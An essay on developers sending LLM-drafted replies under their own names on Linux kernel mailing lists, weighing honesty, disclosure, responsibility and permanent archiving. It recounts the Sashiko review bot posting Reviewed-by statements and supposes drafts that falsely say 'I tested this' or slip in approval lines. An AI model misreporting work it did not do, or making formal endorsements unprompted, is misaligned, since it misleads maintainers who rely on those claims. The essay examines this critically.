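# AI-Drafted Replies Sent Under a Developer's Name on Public Mailing Lists: Honesty, Privacy and Disclosure

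## How public mailing lists, names and sign-offs work

Many open-source software projects, such as the Linux kernel, do their work on public mailing lists. Developers email proposed changes, criticise one another's code and settle disagreements in the replies, and a public archive keeps every message under its sender's name. Some developers now use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text from a prompt, to write part or all of a reply that they send from their own address. A machine-drafted reply is one whose wording comes mainly from an LLM, whoever sends it. Most mailing-list conventions are older than LLMs and barely cover such replies.

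In May 2026 Krzysztof Kozlowski, a kernel maintainer (a developer who decides what enters a given part of the project), complained on social media about two replies that he believed an LLM had written. The first, a long, polished answer from a fellow developer's address, agreed with his comments on a patch, a proposed change to the source code. The second, he said, did not address the points he had raised. He wrote that maintainers have "absolutely ZERO interest in talking to your LLM through you". Another kernel developer read the same messages and was not sure. Kozlowski then quoted an LLM's analysis, which listed repetitive structure and a corporate tone as signs of machine writing but described the answer as technically valid. The analysis listed three possible origins: an engineer who used AI to draft or polish, a model working from detailed notes, or a human text with heavy AI editing.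 The sender took no part in the conversation, and the accusation is based only on style, which is weak evidence.

Kozlowski objected that he could not tell whether a person or a machine had written mail sent from a human address. He did not object to machine-written mail in itself. Sashiko, an LLM-based system that reviews kernel patches, identifies itself as a machine, so he can read its output or skip it.

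### How a list works

A mailing list is an address that forwards each incoming message to all subscribers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* tells contributors to find out who maintains the code they want to change, send the patch to those people and the relevant lists, and put it in the body of the email as plain text. Reviewers can then quote single lines and comment directly beneath them. Contributors have to answer these comments, since "ignoring reviewers is a good way to get ignored in return", and should thank the reviewers and stay polite even with grumpy ones. A developer who is overworked or unsure of their English has an obvious reason to have a model write these replies. Kozlowski suspected something similar when he complained of replies that merely tick a box.

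Mail programs assemble messages into threads using three header fields, which *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2024) describes. Every message should carry a unique Message-ID. A reply repeats its parent's identifier under In-Reply-To and lists the conversation's earlier messages under References, so an archive can rebuild the whole discussion as a tree. A reply is usually addressed to the original sender, with everyone else who received the message in the Cc field. When Sasha Levin (2025), in *docs*, sent a patch proposing rules for AI coding tools, he addressed it to one developer, Jonathan Corbet, and copied two lists. A reply to a single reviewer therefore reaches many people who never wrote to its author, and it enters archives that anyone may copy in full.

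When a maintainer accepts a patch, the explanation at the top becomes part of the permanent code history. Remarks that the contributor placed below a line of three dashes are left out of that history. The cover letter, an email that introduces a series of patches, and all the replies stay in the list archive but don't enter the code history.

Kernel developers have defended email against newer tools for years. *Why kernel development still uses email* (Corbet, 2016) reports a talk by Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, who argued that email is faster than any of the alternatives. The project was then accepting about eight changes an hour from more than 4,000 developers. Kroah-Hartman himself had accepted 9,781 patches in a year, perhaps a third of those he received, so he was receiving roughly 80 a day. He argued that web platforms such as GitHub cope badly with that volume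 and with large numbers of reviewers. Email also works on poor connections and suits blind developers. For him, its most important advantage was that it helps the community grow, because newcomers learn how the project works by reading reviews of other people's code on the list. He also liked that non-native speakers can run email through automatic translation, so a senior maintainer had approved of one form of machine help with correspondence well before the present dispute.

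*Pain points in Git's patch flow* (Contreras, 2021) quotes the kernel developer Theodore Ts'o as saying that code reviews are "fundamentally *discussions*" and that people are used to holding those in an inbox. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who wrote b4, a tool maintainers use to handle emailed patches, objected on social media (as Ryabitsev-Prime) that replacing mailing lists would mean a single point of failure and archives that nobody can export. If review is a discussion, a maintainer needs from a reply both a correct answer and some idea of whether the developer has understood the objection, because the developer will write the next version of the patch.

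### What the From line shows

According to *Update to Internet Message Format to Allow Group Syntax* (Leiba, 2013), the From field in an email header identifies the author, the "person(s) or system(s) responsible for the writing of the message", and the Sender field identifies whoever transmitted it. Leiba gives the example of a secretary who sends a message for someone else. The secretary's address belongs in the Sender field and the other person's in the From field. If the author and transmitter are the same, the message should have no Sender field.

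This only partly settles who the author of a machine draft is, because someone "responsible for the writing" could be whoever composed the sentences or whoever answers for them. An older version of the standard, quoted in Bernstein's *Internet mail message header format*, used From to identify the person "who wished this message to be sent", and a developer who approves a machine draft clearly fits that description. The later wording, however, allows a system to be the author. Leiba gives the example of a nightly monitoring robot with its own From line. On a literal reading, a developer could list the model under From and themselves under Sender. If the developer just presses "reply", readers see only the developer's name and no sign that a model drafted the text.

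The From line also proves little about the name it carries. Leiba notes that a sender can easily fabricate a From address. Mail servers partly make up for this with cryptographic signatures. The archived copy of Levin's message, for instance, records a valid signature for the domain kernel.org over the From, To, Subject and Date fields, among others. Such a signature is good evidence that the message passed through that domain's servers and that nobody has since altered the signed parts, but it is no evidence of who composed the text. Some lists also rewrite the From line of messages they forward so that receiving servers do not reject them. Crocker (2021), in *Email Author Header Field*, proposed a separate Author field to preserve the author information that this rewriting removes.

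Kernel developers already have a way to distinguish a patch's author from its sender, but they have no equivalent for replies. Someone who forwards another person's patch puts a second From line at the top of the message body, and the code history then credits the person named there.

### Signed-off-by and Reviewed-by

Two lines that developers attach to patches come closer to a formal assertion. Signed-off-by stands at the end of a patch's explanation, followed by a name and address, and the person who adds it certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). According to the Linux kernel documentation, the signer certifies one of three things about where the contribution came from:

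- they created it in whole or in part and have the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence;
- it builds on earlier work whose licence, to the best of their knowledge, gives them the right to submit it;
- someone else who certified one of these things gave it to them, and they have not changed it.

In every case the signer also accepts that the contribution is public and that the project will keep a record of it indefinitely and may redistribute that record. The record includes any personal information submitted with the contribution. The kernel project does not accept anonymous sign-offs. Each maintainer who passes the patch along adds another Signed-off-by line, so the lines trace the patch's route into the kernel. Adding one takes little effort, because the version-control program git inserts it when a developer types a two-character option.

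Under Levin's patch, AI agents must not add Signed-off-by, because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The human who submits a patch must review all AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility for that code. Levin's patch also introduced the Assisted-by line, which records the AI tool used. Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that kernel maintainers decided in October 2026 to stop requiring this line.

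Developers began using Reviewed-by without agreeing on what it meant, and Corbet (2007), in *RFC*, a request for comments on the kernel's main list, proposed "an equivalent of the DCO" for it. In the version the project adopted, the reviewer states that they have carried out a technical review, have passed on their concerns and are satisfied with the submitter's response, and consider the change worthwhile and free of known issues that would count against including it. They expressly give no warranty that it works. Reviewed-by is thus an opinion about quality, while Signed-off-by is a certificate about origin and rights. A reviewer can truthfully approve code without knowing where it came from, and a sign-off can be truthful even if the code turns out to be broken.

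In May 2026, Sashiko began posting its own Reviewed-by lines, which raised the question of whether a reviewer must be a person. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, argued that a tool cannot "state" anything or hold an opinion. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that no written rule excluded AI agents and that he trusted Sashiko's reviews more than human ones. Corbet, who wrote the text, conceded that it did not address LLMs because he had not considered automated reviewers, but said that he and everyone who agreed to it had been thinking of humans. Ryabitsev gave a more practical reason for requiring a person. The line is a "person-trailer" that ties the named person to the change, and developers' tools will copy that person on later messages about the code. Sashiko's operator paused the lines the same day. Roeck had a point about the rule's wording, but the people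 who wrote and use the line mostly understood it as a commitment by someone they could write to afterwards.

Neither line covers an ordinary reply. A reviewer usually offers a Reviewed-by in a reply, but the statement concerns the patch, not the wording of the email. A contributor who explains why a lock is necessary, or disputes a reviewer's reading of a hardware manual, formally certifies nothing. Corbet's 2007 draft came slightly closer to covering such messages, with a clause in which the reviewer accepted that the project would keep the tag and "any associated public communications" indefinitely. The adopted statement lacks that clause, and even the draft dealt only with keeping the messages, not with who had written them.

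Replies can still have formal effects. Developers use a third line, Acked-by, to record that someone has looked at a patch and accepts it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, those who merge patches sometimes convert a remark like "yep, looks good to me" into that line by hand. If a model adds such a pleasantry and the sender skims over it, whoever merges the patch could record it in the code history as the sender's approval.

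### Five levels of AI use

"Written with AI" covers very different divisions of labour. For correspondence it helps to distinguish five levels.

| Level | What the sender does | What the LLM does |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | Writes the reply | Corrects spelling, grammar and phrasing |
| Translation | Writes the reply in another language | Puts it into English |
| Draft from notes | Supplies the points, then checks the text | Turns the points into prose |
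| Approved full draft | Reads the draft and approves it | Reads the thread, decides what to answer and writes the reply |
| Unattended agent | Sets the system up | Reads, writes and sends |

These categories can overlap. Heavy correction can leave little of the original phrasing, and a model that expands three notes into four paragraphs will often add reasons that the notes did not contain. Translation is hard to classify because the model chooses all the English words to express the sender's ideas, and the sender may struggle to judge whether the English matches what they meant. When the sender approves a full draft written by the model, their only contribution is the human check, which means reading and approving the message before it goes out. An unattended agent sends replies without this check.

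A reader usually cannot tell the level of AI involvement from the text. The analysis that Kozlowski quoted gives three possible origins, ranging from heavy editing to a draft from notes, and all three assume that an engineer supplied the substance. A reply drafted entirely by AI might have looked much the same, but Kozlowski would then have been arguing with someone who had only read and approved it.

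Kernel developers have drawn similar distinctions for patches. Koolstra (2026), in *coding-assistants*, argued that what a contributor used an LLM for matters more than the fact that they used one, because the purpose may change how a reviewer approaches the patch. Ryabitsev (2026), in *coding-assistants*, tried out a short note listing the uses, such as design, code generation and tests. A similar note for a reply would have to distinguish a translated message from one the sender had only approved.

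How much a machine does is also separate from whether readers know about it. In the March 2026 announcement *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, the system's developers planned to let it email reviews by itself, but only in parts of the kernel whose maintainers opted in. Readers there would know that an unattended agent was writing. If the same program wrote from a developer's personal address, it would be equally autonomous, but its readers would have no way to know.

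### Three separate questions

Arguments about machine-drafted replies often run together three questions that can have different answers for the same message.

Whether an AI-drafted reply is honest depends on what readers take the name in the From line to mean and on whether the sender knows they read it that way. In the thread about Sashiko's tags, the developer Laurent Pinchart observed that maintainers know how much they trust each reviewer, and will accept some people's approval without looking at the patch while ignoring other people's altogether. Developers build that trust partly through their replies, so a reader who is wrong about how a reply was written may also misjudge its sender.

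Disclosing that a model wrote a reply does not settle who is responsible for its mistakes. What the reply tells a reviewer about how the code behaves can be true or false whether or not the developer discloses the model's role. Under Levin's text, the human who submits code is fully responsible for it. For replies, list members have to infer who is responsible from the sender's name.

Even a candid and accurate reply can raise privacy problems. A developer who asks a model to answer a thread may give it the names, addresses and words of everyone in that thread, and whatever the model repeats in the reply goes into the archive. The DCO does little to address this, because signers agree to the indefinite storage of personal information they submit themselves, and a bug reporter whom someone else mentions has signed nothing. If a bug was reported in private, the Linux kernel documentation requires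 the developer to ask the reporter's permission before crediting them in a patch's Reported-by line, but it has no similar rule for naming them in the text of a reply.

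## What a person asserts by sending a machine-drafted reply under their own name

Replies have no equivalent of the Signed-off-by line, the written certificate that a patch carries. What a developer asserts by sending a reply therefore depends on the ordinary practice of telling people things. Sociologists and philosophers of language have studied that practice for decades, mostly without mailing lists or LLMs in mind. This section applies their arguments to replies. For patches, the kernel's written rules already settle some of the same points.

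### Who is speaking

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) argued that the word "speaker" covers three roles. The animator produces the utterance, which in speech means making the sounds. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who has to stand by them. In ordinary conversation one person usually fills all three roles, and listeners assume this. Goffman's exceptions include reading from a script and interpreting a speech into another language. The interpreter voices the words, the original speaker stands by them, and often a third person wrote them.

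In Goffman's terms, a developer who approves a full draft and sends it is both the animator and the principal, while the model does the author's work. Goffman's author selects the sentiments and chooses the words, but LLMs make it easy to separate these tasks. A developer who supplies notes selects the sentiments and leaves the wording to the model, whereas one who approves a full draft leaves both to the model and then adopts the result. A reader trying to judge what a developer thinks has more reason to care who selected the sentiments than who chose the words.

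Kozlowski argues that a tool cannot "state" anything, which in these terms means that a model cannot be a principal. If he is right, only the named sender could be the principal.

Goffman added that a principal always speaks in some capacity, and that people change capacity mid-conversation, as when a committee member "changes hats". Kernel developers do this all the time. The same person may write as the maintainer of a driver, as an employee of the company that makes the chip, or as a volunteer who owns the hardware. A developer who sends a model's draft containing "we will fix this in the next version" has to notice whether they are committing themselves or their employer.

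Goffman calls the "I" in a sentence a figure, meaning a character in the scene the sentence describes. When a model writes "I tested this on two boards and could not reproduce the hang", the "I" is a tester, and every reader will take that tester to be the person in the From line. If nobody ran the test, the sender has made a false statement about their own conduct, which is wrong on any view of ghostwriting. A sender who skims the draft can easily miss the false statement, because such sentences are normal in technical replies.

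### What a signed reply may convey

Readers may take a signed reply to mean that it is true as far as the sender knows, that it expresses the sender's own judgement, that the sender will answer for it, and that the sender wrote it. Depending on how much the sender used AI, some of these claims can be true while others are false.

| Level | True as far as the sender knows | The sender's own judgement | The sender will answer for it | The sender composed it |
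|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from the corrections |
| Translation | Yes, if the English matches the original | Yes | Yes, perhaps with further translation | The original, but not the English |
| Draft from notes | Yes for the notes; added reasons need checking | Yes for the notes; added reasons need the sender's agreement | Yes | The points, but not the prose |
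| Approved full draft | Only as far as the check reaches | Agreement at most | Yes, if the sender can explain it | No |
| Unattended agent | The sender has not seen it | No | Only as the person who set the system up | No |

The approved full draft is the difficult case. "My own judgement" can mean "I agree with this" or "I worked this out", and an honest sender of an approved draft can claim only agreement. That is enough when a maintainer asks whether a developer objects to a new function name, because the maintainer doesn't care how the developer reached a view. But a maintainer who asks why the code takes two locks in an unusual order is partly trying to find out whether the developer has thought about it, and agreeing with a model's explanation is much weaker evidence of that than having worked it out.

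Answering for a reply also involves more than accepting blame. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* describes an influential view on which a person who asserts something commits to its truth. On a mailing list, keeping that commitment means answering follow-up questions, correcting mistakes and changing the code if the explanation turns out to be wrong. A sender who pastes each follow-up question into the model keeps the commitment in form, but the maintainer is then questioning the model through the sender, which is what Kozlowski complained about.

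The sender's implied claim to have written the message matters least in itself, because people don't read kernel mail for the prose. It has mattered as evidence for the other claims. A developer who wrote three specific paragraphs about a locking problem must at least have had the problem in mind, but a model can produce those paragraphs for a developer who hasn't thought about it.

### How much the sender has to know

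Philosophers disagree about what entitles a person to assert something. In *Knowing and asserting*, Williamson (1996) looked for the rules that constitute assertion, by analogy with the rules of a game. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives his answer as the rule that a person must assert only what they know. Asserting something without knowing it is like giving an order without the authority to do so.

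The evidence for this rule comes from how people talk. "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair response to a flat statement, and the speaker cannot reasonably reply that they never claimed to know. "This lock is necessary, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. It also seems improper to state flatly, before the draw, that a given lottery ticket will lose. The ticket is very likely to lose, but nobody knows that it will, and on Williamson's account that is why the statement is improper.

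The lottery case bears on drafts that a sender has barely checked. Suppose 99 out of every 100 claims a model makes about locking are right. A sender who repeats one of them purely because of that record is very likely to be right, but may still not know enough to state it flatly. The comparison is imperfect, because people do learn things from reference books that contain occasional errors, and a claim made by a model that has processed the relevant code has more support than a ticket holder's belief that their ticket will lose. Still, a sender who opens the file and traces the callers has a much better answer to "How do you know?" than "the model is usually right".

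Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, rejected the knowledge rule. She argued that an assertion is proper if it is reasonable for the speaker to believe it, even if the speaker doesn't. Her best-known case is a teacher whose religious faith prevents her from believing in evolution, but who recognises how strong the evidence is and teaches it anyway. Lackey considers the teacher's assertions proper. By the same reasoning, a developer who has gone through a model's analysis and recognises that the evidence supports it could send it while privately unconvinced, even though it isn't their own judgement. They would have to cut any sentence beginning "I'm convinced that", since it would misreport what they believe.

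Other philosophers let the standard vary. In Sanford Goldberg's view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, the standard depends partly on what everyone in the conversation can reasonably assume about one another's needs and the quality of the available information. Developers trading guesses about a rare crash can tolerate a statement that turns out to be wrong. An answer to "did you test this on real hardware?" has to meet a higher standard. It is close to what Fricker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion*, calls a "telling", an assertion meant to let the hearer know what the speaker already knows. Fricker holds tellings to the knowledge rule.

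The dispute is unresolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* reports Peter Pagin's objection that chess players rarely argue about the rules of chess, while philosophers argue constantly about the supposed rule of assertion. It also reports Herman Cappelen's more radical view that no distinct act of assertion exists. A mailing list cannot take an exact threshold from this literature, but under nearly all the proposed rules, a sender does wrong by approving a factual claim with no better reason to believe it than its fluent wording.

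### Experts who pass on someone else's answer

Lackey also argued that knowing something is sometimes not enough to entitle a person to assert it. *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (Bird and Hills, 2024) quotes her main example in full. A patient's scans arrive on the day off of Matilda, an oncologist, and Nancy, a competent student in oncology training, reviews them. Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then gives the patient this diagnosis as a plain fact. Lackey accepts that Matilda knows it, because Nancy is reliable, but holds that she should not have stated it flatly, because an oncologist should be able to explain or justify a diagnosis at least in part, and Matilda cannot.

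A developer who approves a full draft has more information than Matilda did, because the model usually supplies reasons along with its conclusion. But if the developer has not followed those reasons, they are in much the same position as she was once a maintainer asks a question that the draft does not answer. Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, draw a more general lesson from Lackey's cases, that some assertions require a certain kind of understanding which second-hand knowledge does not supply.

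Bird and Hills think Lackey is wrong about Matilda. Science and medicine depend on experts passing on results they have not checked. During the COVID-19 pandemic Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, regularly briefed the public on other people's analyses, and nobody thought this improper. They also describe a haematologist whose laboratory sends her only the result when a blood test is straightforward and the underlying data when it isn't. She can properly tell a patient that he is anaemic without having seen the data, and repeating the analysis would waste her time.

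This is a serious argument for letting developers rely on models, but the haematologist can trust the bare results because the laboratory reliably recognises the difficult cases and passes them to her. A developer who skims a draft needs similar grounds to think the model will flag the points where it may be wrong. Without them, the developer may not know that the content is true, and then Bird and Hills's defence does not apply.

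Bird and Hills also give some support to readers who want disclosure, because they trace the wrong in such cases to the expectations that a relationship creates. In another of Lackey's examples, a NASA manager called Smith has neglected his duties and tells a congressional hearing what caused the Challenger shuttle disaster, relying entirely on a co-worker's brief remark. Bird and Hills compare him with Jones, an engineer at a hearing on nuclear plants, who mentions the same cause in passing as an example of a failed seal. Jones has not studied the disaster either, but she cheats nobody, whereas Smith lets the committee down because it invited him to apply his expertise to that very question.

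A developer who has to explain why their driver disables interrupts is in Smith's position, because the maintainer has asked them as the person who wrote the code. If the same developer mentions a well-known hardware fault in passing, the case is closer to Jones's, and it hardly matters where the sentence came from.

Bird and Hills also point out that Smith's record shows he is reliable when he uses his own expertise, but not how well he chooses his informants. Pinchart observes that maintainers know how far to trust each reviewer, and this trust rests on the same kind of record. Years of good replies show that a developer understands memory management, but not how well they spot errors in a model's account of it. Maintainers could learn this too, but only if they knew which replies a model had drafted.

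### When silence misleads

Failing to mention the model is not in itself a lie. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, defines lying as saying something one knows to be untrue, and someone who simply sends the reply has said nothing about who chose the words. Answering "no" when asked whether an LLM drafted it would be a lie.

People can deceive without lying, however. In one of Barber's examples, a speaker who wants to pass for an orphan says that her parents went to the top of their high-rise "and jumped", leaving out that they had a trampoline there. In another, which he takes from Kant, a man says nothing but puts his luggage outside the front door so that his neighbours will think he is leaving town. A developer who adds a few typos to a machine draft so that it looks hand-typed is deceiving people in the same way.

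Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argued that misleading someone is no better than lying to them, except in certain very special contexts, though many people think it is less bad. In Barber's reconstruction of her argument, a moral difference would have to come from the outcome, the motive or the method. The outcome and the motive are the same in both cases, and the choice between a false sentence and a carefully evasive one is too trivial a difference of method to matter. If Saul is right, a developer who deliberately lets a maintainer believe that the developer has worked through an objection gains no moral credit for avoiding an outright falsehood.

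Barber agrees that lying is not a special category of wrong, but thinks that methods can matter. Taking a neighbour's bicycle at night differs from asking for it, even if the neighbour would never miss it. He therefore identifies a category, communicative dishonesty, that is wider than lying but narrower than deception in general. It concerns what a person expresses, outright or not, which he ties to what they intend to communicate. Most people don't intend to communicate anything about who or what wrote a message when their mail program fills in their name. On this account their silence is probably not dishonest, though it can still leave readers with a false belief.

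Saul and Barber are mainly concerned with people who set out to deceive, and most senders of machine drafts probably do not. It seems fair to hold these senders to a weaker standard, under which silence is a fault when readers have a false belief about how a reply was written, the belief affects what they do, and the sender knows this or ought to. Suppose a maintainer spends an hour explaining the history of a design because a newcomer seemed, from their questions, to be curious about it. If a model came up with the questions and the newcomer only approved them, the maintainer may have spent that hour on someone who did not want the explanation. A newcomer who has seen maintainers complain about this ought to know that maintainers can be misled in this way.

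All of this depends on what readers expect, and expectations change. Readers don't assume that a writer did without a spellchecker just because the reply doesn't mention one. If everyone on a list assumed that a model had drafted any given reply, leaving out a disclosure could not mislead them about how it was written. The disagreement over the reply that Kozlowski criticised shows that expectations are not yet that uniform. If they became so, readers would put less weight on every careful reply, including those from people who did all the work themselves. The burden of disclosure would then shift to those people, who would need some way to say that they had not used a model.

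### Accepted and condemned ghostwriting

*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) compares AI use with older forms of ghostwriting, citing work on ghostwriters from the Jazz Age onwards and on ghostwriting in medical journals. The comparison is useful because people's reactions to ghostwriting vary so much from case to case.

Few people mind that a speechwriter wrote a president's speech or that a secretary drafted a company director's letter. Audiences know this happens. They also want to learn the position of the president or the company, and the person who delivers or signs the text has the authority to commit the office to it. In Goffman's terms, the audience is interested in the principal.

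People react very differently to medical ghostwriting. Typically, a drug company pays a writer to prepare a paper that favours its product, and an academic who did little of the research signs it as author. Doctors who read the paper take the name to mean that an independent expert examined the data and reached these conclusions. Both parts of that belief are false, and patients may receive the wrong treatment as a result.

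Researchers who have done a study themselves can hire a professional writer to draft the paper, thank that writer in the acknowledgements and publish without scandal, because they did the work that readers credit them with and the paper hides no commercial interest. The condemned cases are wrong because readers rely on the signer's own expert judgement, the signer has not exercised it, and the arrangement conceals this along with the interests of whoever paid.

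Replies on a mailing list fall on both sides of this line. A note that the next version of a patch will arrive on Tuesday resembles the secretary's letter. A defence of the patch's locking scheme is closer to the medical paper, because the name is supposed to stand for somebody's technical judgement. There is often no hidden interest, since a volunteer who uses a model to answer a reviewer is usually not concealing a sponsor. But there can be one if a company has its staff send generated answers to every objection to get its driver merged. Each answer might be defensible, but maintainers would think they were talking to individual engineers when they were arguing with a company's campaign.

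The kernel's documentation includes an instruction to thank reviewers, and models readily produce such thanks. A grateful developer who lets a model phrase the thanks deceives nobody about their feelings. If the developer has not read the review, the thanks are hollow whether the developer or a model wrote them.

### Responsibility for a draft

It may seem unfair to blame a sender for a serious error in a machine-drafted reply they did not write. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have alternatives to choose from. The operator of an ordinary machine meets these conditions by following the manual. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns from traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting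 on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory.

Matthias discussed a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, and he rejected the obvious remedy of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He reasoned that the system was meant for places without such an expert, and that a clinic that had one would not need the machine.

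On a mailing list, the sender can usually check the draft before it has any effect, so it hardly matters that nobody could have predicted what the model would write. A competent sender who approves an error is responsible for it in the same way as one who repeats a colleague's mistake. Matthias's objection applies when a developer uses a model because they cannot follow the reviewer's argument, since they lack the expertise to check the draft. The problem is worse with unattended agents because nobody sees the message before it goes out, though whoever chose to let the software write to strangers unsupervised can still answer for that choice.

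Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the opposite mistake, putting too much blame on one person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, four minutes and twenty seconds after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot could no longer work, and two relatively junior pilots, who had mostly flown aircraft that need more monitoring than steering, reacted wrongly. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the fault and had begun to replace the sensors.

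US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Elish objects that automation has spread control among many parties, while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. Levin's requirement that the human submitter take full responsibility for AI-generated code is similar, and many people would apply the same principle to AI-drafted replies. One could worry that this principle places too little responsibility on employers and the companies that sell models.

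The natural answer to Elish is that a sender can refuse to send. Delaying a draft won't cause a crash, so the sender can check it, rewrite it, ask for another week or admit that they don't know. They can also delete any sentence they cannot verify. This puts them in a very different position from the technicians in another of Elish's examples, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, who had no means of knowing that a software error was giving patients massive overdoses. For a volunteer who answers one thread in their own time, this answer seems to me right in substance, because the decision that matters, whether to send the message, is entirely theirs.

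Work pressure makes it harder for a sender to refuse drafts. An employee whose manager counts answered threads, or who starts each morning with forty drafts to approve, can refuse any one draft but not most of them. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally declines as automation increases, and experiments on how well people check machine drafts test whether something similar happens with text. The sender in such a workplace still owes the list a correction when a reply is wrong. The employer who set the pace also deserves a share of the blame, which is not reduced by holding the sender fully responsible.

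### Whether a human check makes disclosure unnecessary

Opponents of disclosure can argue that readers have everything they are entitled to rely on if the developer has verified the draft's claims, agrees with its reasoning and can defend it under questioning. The maintainer then has a true answer and a competent person who stands behind it, so it does not matter where the sentences came from. They can also argue that disclosure might do harm. Readers may dismiss a sound argument once they learn that a model phrased it, which would most hurt people who use models because their English is weak. Careless senders are also the least likely to disclose, so the label would mostly mark conscientious ones.

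This argument holds only if senders check their drafts well enough to catch the errors that matter, including invented tests and reasons they never had, and if readers use replies mainly for their content rather than to assess the sender. The claim about harm also requires that readers would judge labelled replies unfairly, rather than just read them more carefully.

Supporters of disclosure can grant that a perfect check would remove most of the danger, but point out that readers cannot see the check. A developer who spent an afternoon with the code before approving a reply could send the same text as one who spent twenty seconds. The maintainer has to decide how closely to verify the answer, how much time to spend on a response and whether to trust this developer with more of the code, and all these decisions depend on what the developer understands. The maintainer has no reliable way to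 find out how the reply came about, but the sender can explain it in a sentence.

The case for a disclosure rule depends on senders' checks of machine drafts often being superficial, on readers still taking a well-argued reply as a sign of understanding, and on readers making better decisions if they know how the reply was written. It also depends on enough senders disclosing honestly. If only the careful ones do, readers may start to assume that unlabelled replies are handwritten, and careless senders will gain credit from the rule.

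The case against disclosure is most convincing for grammar correction and for translations the sender can check, because the judgement is plainly the sender's own. It is least convincing when a model drafts a full reply defending a technical decision and the sender approves it, because the maintainer will be wrong about who did the reasoning even if the sender checked the draft flawlessly. A bare "AI-assisted" label would not distinguish these cases. The maintainer would know which parts to verify if the sender wrote, "a model drafted this, and I have checked the locking claims against the code but not run the test".

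## What public archives keep: errors, corrections and personal data

A developer who approves a wrong draft can apologise the same afternoon, but the wrong message stays in the archive, where people will later look for answers. Suppose a reviewer asks how a network driver handles an interrupt, the signal a device sends when it needs the processor to respond. The developer has a model write the answer, and the draft includes the false sentence "the controller clears this interrupt when the driver reads the status register". The developer skims the draft and sends it. Although the sentence is about code, no sign-off covers it because it is in a reply.

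### How one reply spreads

The list server delivers the reply to every subscriber within minutes, and the developer cannot recall those copies. The official archive of the kernel's lists, lore.kernel.org, also keeps a copy. It runs on public-inbox, a program that stores messages in git, the system also used for the kernel's code. According to *List archives on lore.kernel.org*, the collection goes back to 1998 and anyone may copy all of it. The whole collection takes more than 20 gigabytes of disk space, which an ordinary laptop has room for, and a free tool called grokmirror keeps the copy up to date. A one-line public-inbox command copies a single list. Developers can also import messages from the archive into their mail accounts, the method that *lore.kernel.org* recommends to Gmail users.

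Public archives also take in copies that other people have kept. Anyone who wants an existing list added must supply as complete an archive as possible, according to *Adding list archives to lore.kernel.org*, and subscribers have donated their personal archives to fill in the early years. A message missing from the official record may still be in somebody's mailbox.

Search engines and independent archives copy the lists without permission. In October 2024, a proposal to drop Huawei from the kernel's list of maintainers, sent under the name Vladimir Putin, had disappeared from lore.kernel.org. In *lore.kernel.org getting senile ?*, list member metux (2024) pointed out that Google still indexed the message and that another archive, marc.info, still had the whole thread.

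The reply about the interrupt may also end up in the code history. The kernel's archive guide asks developers who refer to a list discussion in a commit message (the explanation stored with each change) to link to it by its Message-ID. A maintainer who accepts the driver might link to the reply to explain why the code never acknowledges the interrupt. Hamano (2023), in *doc*, explained why such links are better when he changed the ones in git's documentation. Links to an older archive, Gmane, had stopped working when Gmane stopped serving pages, whereas a Message-ID lets a reader find the same message elsewhere "even if lore goes down". A reader can also use the Message-ID to find copies in other archives if lore deletes the message.

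Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and the commits before it, so editing an old commit message would change the identifier of every later commit. Kernel developers won't do that to fix one wrong sentence about a status register.

Formal lines such as Reviewed-by can get from a reply into the code history with even less human attention, because maintainers' tools collect them automatically, including any that a model added to a draft unnoticed. When Kozlowski objected to Sashiko's Reviewed-by lines, Greg Kroah-Hartman advised its operator to report clean results in some form "that our tools will not pick up".

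Developers of language models may also copy the archive. Ryabitsev-Prime complained that a network of bots was crawling lore.kernel.org while pretending to be b4, his tool, and remarked that anyone who wanted the messages for AI training could clone the repositories instead. He was guessing at the crawlers' purpose, so this is weak evidence that any particular company trains on the archive, but nothing technical prevents it. A model trained on the thread may later repeat the false claim to another developer with the same chip.

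### Why a correction may not reach the reader

Three weeks later the driver hangs on real hardware. The developer finds the mistake and replies, "Sorry, that was wrong, the driver has to acknowledge it." People still following the thread will see the correction. Someone who searches for the chip's name two years later will probably find the first message, because it contains the confident explanation.

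A page on lore.kernel.org shows the text of one message above a list of the thread's other messages. If a reply keeps the old subject line, the list shows only its date and author's name, so a correction looks the same there as a reply containing only "thanks". In the dispute over Sashiko's lines, the thread reached at least 55 messages in four days, and few visitors would open all of them to check whether someone had withdrawn a claim.

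A changed subject line stands out because public-inbox prints it in full. In the thread around *Indicating the mirror's origin* (Ryabitsev, 2023), the list shows only a name and date for each reply until Eric Wong, who develops public-inbox, changes the subject to propose a new feature.

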